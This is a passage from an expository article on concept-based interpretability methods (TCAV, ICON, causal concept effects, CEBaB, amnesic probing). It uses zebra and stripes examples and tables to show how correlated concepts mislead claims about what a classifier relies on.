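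A proportional rule would give the right answer for both models in the table, 0 / 100 and 50 / 50. Like Shapley R², it averages over all orders, but it weights them so that a variable with no effect of its own gets nothing. Cho and Joseph give an example with three variables whose coefficients are 1, 1 and 0.001, and the third has a 0.9 correlation with the first. The third gets 20% under the Shapley rule and 0.00005% under the proportional one.

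Rane and colleagues didn't include this rule in their comparison. In Grömping's simulations, the rule's estimates varied more from sample to sample than Shapley shares when the variables were positively correlated. The rule also requires a regression for every subset of the concepts, which means over a billion regressions for 30 concepts. Cho and Joseph reduce the number by first selecting the variables that seem to matter.

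A concept with a share of zero can still be harmful, even under a rule that divides the variance well. Grömping points out that a variable can cause the others yet have no effect once they are known. Suppose a portrait classifier uses beards and neckties. When both are labelled, "male" adds nothing and gets a share of zero, but the classifier still treats men and women differently.

### The outcome and the unexplained share

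Including the outcome among the labels creates a similar difficulty. Suppose the zebra output is one point for stripes plus one point for a horse-shaped body. In the example set of 100 pictures, the label "zebra" has a correlation of 0.91 with this output, and each of the two concepts has a correlation of 0.89. "Zebra" therefore enters first and is credited with 83% of the variance, leaving 17% for stripes and bodies together. Rane and colleagues treat the outcome's share as a stand-in for features beyond the labelled concepts, but this model uses only the two labelled concepts.

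The brain-age result is open to the same doubt. The 77% share attributed to true age is close to the 75% of the variance in age that the network's estimates explain. Any network that estimated age this well would give age a large share, whichever features of the scan it used. The first of the two checks matters because it tests whether the estimates get worse when a concept no longer predicts age.

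The unexplained share is more informative than anything a single CAV provides, but labelled concepts can still get false credit. The earlier model that uses only grass is an example. With the same shares of grass as before and labels for only stripes and bodies, ICON attributes about 39% of the output's variance to the body and nearly 3% to stripes, and leaves 59% unexplained. The large remainder is a correct sign that something is missing, but an analyst who looked only at the ranking would still wrongly conclude that the model relies mainly on the body.

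It is also hard to say when the remainder is large enough to matter. In the skin-cancer models, about 80% or more of the variance was unexplained at every hidden layer, even in the clean model. At the output, it was still about 55% for the clean model and 42% for the one trained with the artifact in 40% of melanomas. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the remainder includes both missing concepts and labelled ones that the layer encodes non-linearly, and that ICON can't separate the two.

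### Variance in a layer and use by the output

A concept can account for much of a layer's variance without affecting the output. In the ToyBrains networks, the 13 concepts that were visible in the picture but irrelevant to the outcome accounted for 72 to 84% of the true importance at the first hidden layer tested, but 1 to 2% at the output. Even a perfect estimate of the shares in that layer would therefore have ranked mostly irrelevant concepts at the top.

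Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to output two independent features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned both perfectly. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the last layer before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. Both features had the same role in that layer, since the network only had to read each one off.

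Part of the gap came from the order of learning. When the networks learned the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, although the easy feature still explained more variance. ICON's shares can therefore reflect how a network was trained as well as what it uses.

Rane and colleagues recommend following each concept through several layers up to the output. This helps with irrelevant concepts, which should fade as the microscope artifact did in the clean model. It helps less with a concept like the hard feature, whose small share in a hidden layer could easily be mistaken for noise. The shares at the output come closer to measuring how much the model uses each concept, but they still describe correlations in the audit data. Rane and colleagues advise confirming any concept that ICON singles out with a separate test.

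## What a concept score can show about a model's reliance

After a TCAV analysis, an analyst may write that "the model relies on stripes". Depending on the evidence, that sentence can stand for any of four claims, listed here from weakest to strongest:

1. Readability: a classifier can read "striped" from a layer's activations.
2. Vector sensitivity: the zebra output changes when the activations move along the vector labelled "striped".
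3. Adjusted sensitivity: the output changes along a "striped" vector estimated with the other labelled concepts held fixed.
4. Reliance: changing only the stripes in the picture changes the output.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What entanglement does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | Accuracy on new pictures where stripes and bodies are uncorrelated | Inflates the accuracy if the test pictures share the correlation |
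| Vector sensitivity | Derivatives along the vector, compared with those of random vectors | Leaves the claim true but makes the label "striped" misleading |
| Adjusted sensitivity | Derivatives along a vector from a balanced set or a joint regression | Can still enter through concepts without labels |
| Reliance | Pairs of inputs that differ only in their stripes | Does no harm, unless the edit itself changes something else |

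In the two-concept example, a classifier that detects only horse-shaped bodies would identify stripes with 80% accuracy, because the two labels agree in 80 of the 100 pictures. On a balanced set, its accuracy would fall to 50%.

For the earlier model that uses only the body, the second claim is true and the third is false, because the derivative is 0.51 along the tilted vector and 0 along the joint-regression vector. ICON's shares also adjust for other labels, but they don't show that a model relies on a concept either.

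Adjusted sensitivity can also miss reliance, because a derivative measures only the effect of a tiny change. Suppose the zebra output rises with the stripe coordinate up to 0.5 and then stays flat. The derivative is zero for a fully striped animal, which has a coordinate of 1, even though painting out the stripes would take the output from its maximum to its minimum.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) examined 186 claims from 50 papers about the internals of models. Readers could take roughly half of the claims to mean more than the method had established, for instance when a paper reported that a layer "encodes" a concept because a classifier could read it there. Joshi and colleagues call this a pilot study and attribute the problem more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

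### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, turned reliance into a quantity. Let f(I) be the model's output for image I, and let C be 1 if the image shows the concept and 0 if not. The causal concept effect is

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

E stands for the average over images, and "do" means that someone sets the concept and leaves everything else unchanged. Without "do", the formula would compare the average output for images that happen to show the concept with the average for those that don't. For the model that uses only the body, this comparison gives 0.6 for stripes, the same error as in the mean-difference vector. The causal concept effect is 0, because adding stripes never changes that model's output.

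The definition assumes that it is possible to change one concept without changing the others. Goyal and colleagues note that this can fail for concepts that exclude each other. For example, making a plain blue square red also removes the blue.

The effect also depends on the process that produces the images. Painting stripes on photographs of horses can affect a model differently from painting them on photographs of shirts. Because CaCE is an average, it can also hide effects that cancel out. If stripes raise the output by 0.3 on half the images and lower it by 0.3 on the rest, CaCE is zero even though the model responds to stripes in every image. Looking at the individual differences as well would reveal this.

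### Red and green bars

Goyal and colleagues compared TCAV with a known effect using computer-drawn pictures of a single bar, which was horizontal or vertical and red or green. They trained a small network to recognise the orientation, then redrew every test picture in the other colour, keeping the bar's position and width the same. The average difference in the network's output gives the causal concept effect of colour exactly.

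They repeated this with training sets in which colour and orientation were correlated to different degrees:

| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect of colour | Simple comparison | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the top row, the network ignored colour completely. The simple comparison still gave 0.21, about what one would expect from any accurate network, because 60% of red bars but only 40% of green bars were horizontal.

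A concept with no effect should have a TCAV score of about 0.5, not 0. The scores in the table rise roughly in line with the true effect. But in another version, with red in 90% of horizontal bars and 10% of vertical ones, the TCAV score was 1.0 although the true effect was again zero. A network that ignored colour therefore got the same score as one in which colour moved the output by 0.58.

Goyal and colleagues think the correlation between colour and orientation probably caused TCAV's error. That is plausible, but Schrouff and colleagues later got high colour scores for similar bars without any correlation, so some of the error may come from counting the signs of derivatives even when they are tiny.

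The experiment also shows that a correlation in the training data reveals little about reliance. At 90% and 10%, colour was a good clue to orientation, but the network learned to classify orientation without it. At 99% and 1%, the network relied heavily on colour. Reliance also depends on how difficult the task is. Goyal and colleagues pasted an object into photographs of rooms and trained a network to tell bathrooms from showers, which look alike. With the object in 99% of bathrooms and 1% of showers, the object's true effect was 0.69. When they chose scenes that were easy to tell apart, the network did not use the object.

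### Letting a generator make the edit

An ordinary photograph can't simply be redrawn with one setting changed. Goyal and colleagues therefore trained an image generator called a conditional variational autoencoder. One part, the encoder, compresses an image into a short code. The other, the decoder, turns a code back into an image, and also receives the labels for the class and the concept. They used it in two ways:

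- With the decoder alone, they drew a random code and decoded it twice, once with the concept label set to 1 and once with it set to 0. The difference between the classifier's outputs for the two images estimates the effect.
- With both parts, they encoded a real image, decoded it with the concept label flipped, and compared the classifier's outputs for the original and the new image.

The decoder alone estimated the effects on the bars well, giving 0.59 where the true effect was 0.58 and 0.44 where it was 0.39. The version with both parts gave 0.30 and 0.04 for the same cases, so it would have led an analyst to dismiss an effect of 0.39 as negligible. One possible reason is that the code for a red bar still contains some of its redness, so the decoder draws the bar partly red even when the label specifies green.

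A generator can also learn the correlation it is supposed to remove. If most training photographs of bicycles include a car, the decoder may add a car whenever it is given the label "bicycle". The estimate for bicycles then includes the effect of cars, as it would with an entangled vector. The problem is worse for zebras. Every training photograph labeled "zebra" shows stripes, so nobody knows in advance what the decoder will produce for a zebra without them.

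Goyal and colleagues propose checking that the class label has a large effect and that a random dummy label has an effect close to zero. On coloured digits, the effects were 0.152 out of a possible 0.2 for the class label and 0.003 for the dummy label. Failing either check would be a bad sign, but passing both is only weak reassurance. The dummy label is unrelated to everything else in the images, so there is no correlated concept for the generator to entangle with it. A harder check would use a dummy label that is correlated with a real concept and that the classifier is known not to use.

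### Restaurant reviews edited by people

People can make edits that are hard to automate. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews. Each edit changed what the review conveyed about the food, service, ambiance or noise, and was supposed to leave the rest alone. An edit might turn "excellent lobster" into "terrible lobster" but keep the rude waiter. The edits brought the collection to 15,089 texts. Five other workers then labelled every aspect of each text, and the majority agreed with the editor's goal in 99% of cases.

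Abraham and colleagues trained language models to predict a review's overall rating from one to five stars. The change in a model's output between two versions of a review is the individual causal concept effect. For BERT, an older language model, changing an aspect from negative to positive had these average effects, in stars:

| Aspect | Change in people's ratings | Change in BERT's ratings |
|---|---|---|
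| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

BERT reacted to food and noise much as people did, but it reacted more strongly than people to service and ambiance. If reviewers who praise the service usually like the food as well, the model may have learned to treat good service as a sign of a good meal. A concept vector can't establish whether it did, but the edited reviews provide a direct measure of the model's response.

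The researchers then checked how well several explanation methods predicted these individual effects. One measure was the cosine distance between the predicted and actual changes in the model's outputs. This distance is 0 if the two changes point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular. For BERT, TCAV's average distance was 1.00, the same as for random predictions. It was between 1.00 and 1.02 for all four models tested.

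A simple baseline reached 0.61 for BERT. To predict how the model's output would change if the food in a review became bad, it used another review with bad food and the same labels for service, ambiance and noise, and took the difference between the model's outputs for the two reviews. This is the idea behind adjusted sensitivity, applied to whole inputs instead of vectors. In the zebra case, the baseline would compare zebras with brown horses. For the model that uses only the body, the difference would correctly be zero. The baseline would still give the wrong answer for a model that uses only grass, since grass is more common in pictures of zebras than in pictures of brown horses.

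TCAV's poor result in this comparison is good evidence that the method doesn't predict the effect of a particular edit, but it doesn't show that entanglement caused the failure. Abraham and colleagues used the derivatives themselves instead of counting their signs, but TCAV, unlike the baseline, still had no information about the direction of an edit. Its output for "food" is the same whether the review changes from bad food to good or from good to bad. The actual effects have opposite signs, so if both kinds of edit are equally common, the distances average about 1 even for a perfect food vector.

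Human edits aren't perfect either. In 176 cases, two edits shared the same original review and the same goal. Most of these pairs had ratings within one star of each other, but the ratings weren't always identical. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) therefore call human-written edits an imperfect proxy for the true effect. They defined explicit causal rules for how concepts influence one another and had a language model write texts, such as a job applicant's CV, from the resulting values. To make an edit, they changed one concept, reapplied the rules with all random influences fixed, and had the model write a new text.

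This makes the reference effect exact for the artificial texts, but that effect is slightly different from reliance. If the rules make concept B depend on concept A, changing A also changes B, and the effect includes both changes. To measure reliance on A alone, an analyst would have to hold B fixed. Comparing matched texts again worked best in these tests, this time with similarity measured by a model trained on the same data. Toker and colleagues still found a lot of room for improvement.

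### Deleting a concept and watching accuracy fall

An analyst can edit the activations instead of the inputs, which takes less work. In amnesic probing, the analyst trains a linear classifier to detect a concept, removes the classifier's direction from the activations, and repeats this until no linear classifier can detect the concept. If the model's accuracy on its main task then falls, the analyst concludes that the model was using the concept.

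A tilted vector can produce such a fall in a model that never used the concept. Take the model that outputs the body coordinate as its value for "zebra", and count any output above 0.5 as "zebra". Removing the vector v = (0.86, 0.51) replaces each activation a by a − (a · v)v. Without noise, the outputs change as follows:

| Picture | Number | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 40 | 1 | 0.29 |
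| Striped shirt | 10 | 0 | −0.44 |
| Brown horse | 10 | 1 | 0.74 |
| Teapot | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Before the deletion, the model classifies everything correctly except the brown horses, for an accuracy of 90%. Afterwards it also misclassifies every zebra, and its accuracy drops to 50%. An analyst would conclude that the model had relied on stripes, but removing the true direction, (1, 0), would have left all its outputs unchanged. The deletion also makes the model respond to stripes, so adding them now lowers the output by 0.44.

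Kumar and colleagues proved that this kind of mixing occurs under the conditions described earlier, where the widest-margin classifier gives weight to a second concept. They also proved that repeated deletion keeps shrinking the activations as long as each new classifier finds a new direction, so enough rounds may leave nothing useful.

To test this on trained language models, they built "clean" classifiers by training only on examples with the same value of the unwanted concept. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the unwanted concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" or "never". Deleting a concept that a classifier doesn't use should not change its accuracy, but accuracy fell to the level of guessing whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the deletion. On two collections of tweets, where the concepts were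 the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%.

Stopping early doesn't solve the problem. In an artificial text task, the classifier had to detect number words, and sentence length was the concept to delete. The two labels agreed in 80% of the examples, as stripes and bodies do in the two-concept example. When accuracy first dropped, changing the sentence length moved the classifier's output by about 25 percentage points, more than it did before any deletion.

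Deletion is useful in some cases. In the CEBaB comparison, the same deletion procedure predicted the direction of effects in BERT as well as the baseline did, with a distance of 0.59. For GPT-2, another language model, it did no better than chance. It also misjudged the size of the effects in BERT more than random predictions did. Even with a pure vector, deletion can produce activations that no real input would cause, and later layers may respond to them oddly.

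Kumar and colleagues recommend first testing a deletion method on a clean classifier, which the method should leave unchanged. Joint subspace estimation passed a test of this kind. They also suggest a measure that needs no deletion, which compares a model's accuracy on examples that break the correlation with a clean model's accuracy on the same examples. In their artificial task, this measure had a correlation of 0.83 with the effect of changing the concept. For the zebra classifier, the examples would be striped shirts and brown horses. The model that uses only the body gets all the brown horses wrong. This is a strong hint that it relies on the body, and getting it requires no edited pictures, but it is only a hint because brown horses and zebras differ in more than their stripes.

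### Concepts that never come apart

All these tests need some inputs that show one concept without the other. The third version of Elements had none for red and triangles, which always appeared together. Likewise, if every striped thing in the available pictures is a zebra and every horse-shaped animal is striped, the "striped" and "horse-shaped body" vectors are the same. Researchers can reasonably disagree about what that means.

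On one view, the shared vector may be an accurate description. The activations of such pictures contain only the sum u1 + u2, so keeping the two apart would not help a network that has to save space. Prieto and colleagues note that a linear compression of features that are correlated in pairs can place both members of a pair on the same point. If so, the two have fused into a single feature, and asking whether it stands for stripes or for bodies imposes a distinction that the network never learned. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) raises the related concern that forcing vectors to be perpendicular may distort the concepts if their alignment reflects a real relationship in meaning.

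On the other view, the network still does something definite when it receives a striped shirt, even if nobody has shown it one. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised. They look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Here are five models that agree on every zebra and teapot:

| What the zebra output depends on | Zebra | Striped shirt | Brown horse | Teapot |
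|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Body only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Half on each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both required | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

We can't tell these models apart by analyzing their outputs for zebras and teapots. Joshi and colleagues would call them an equivalence class, a set of explanations that the evidence can't distinguish. The outputs for one striped shirt and one brown horse are enough to identify the right row.

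I think the second view is right about reliance, since reliance concerns what happens when someone changes the input. But the table also supports part of the first view. In the bottom three rows, the output can't be attributed to either concept alone, and the effect of one concept can depend on the other. If the model requires both concepts, removing the stripes from a zebra takes the output from 1 to 0, but adding stripes to a teapot does nothing. If either concept is enough, removing the zebra's stripes does nothing, but adding stripes to the teapot takes the output from 0 to 1. In both cases, whether the model relies on stripes depends on which pictures the analyst changes.

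Striped shirts may be unfamiliar to the network, so its response to them shows how it generalises, which may differ from how it processed the zebras in its training data. The test therefore can't rule out that the network used a fused feature for those zebras. This limit matters less if the goal is to predict how the model will respond to striped shirts. Some pairs of concepts can't be separated at all. No picture could show a square without four sides, so testing which of the two properties matters is neither possible nor necessary.

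### Rewriting the claim about stripes

Suppose an analyst audits the model that uses only the body, with the noise variance of 0.25 used before, and carries out all the tests. Each result supports a different sentence:

| Result | What the analyst can write |
|---|---|
| A classifier finds stripes with 84% accuracy on balanced pictures | "Stripes can be read from this layer, even when body shape gives no clue." |
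| The TCAV score for "striped" is 1 | "The zebra output rises along a vector estimated from striped pictures, 80% of which showed horse-shaped bodies." |
| The derivative along the joint-regression vector is about 0 | "With body shape held fixed, we found no sensitivity to stripes in this layer." |
| Repainting the coats in 200 zebra photographs changes nothing | "Removing the stripes from these zebras doesn't affect the zebra output." |

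All four sentences are true of a model that does not rely on stripes. The sentence about repainting is limited to zebras because a model for which either concept alone is enough would give the same result. The analyst would have to add stripes to plain objects to tell the two models apart.

If repainting lowers the output, the analyst should check that removing the stripes caused the drop, rather than traces of the editing. One way is to repaint some coats with their original stripes. If this control doesn't change the output, the analyst can write, for example, that "removing the stripes from zebra photographs like these lowers the zebra output by 0.4 on average".

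Often the TCAV score is the only evidence, and an accurate description of the result is then "the zebra output is sensitive to a direction that may combine stripes with horse-shaped bodies, and we haven't tested which of them matters".
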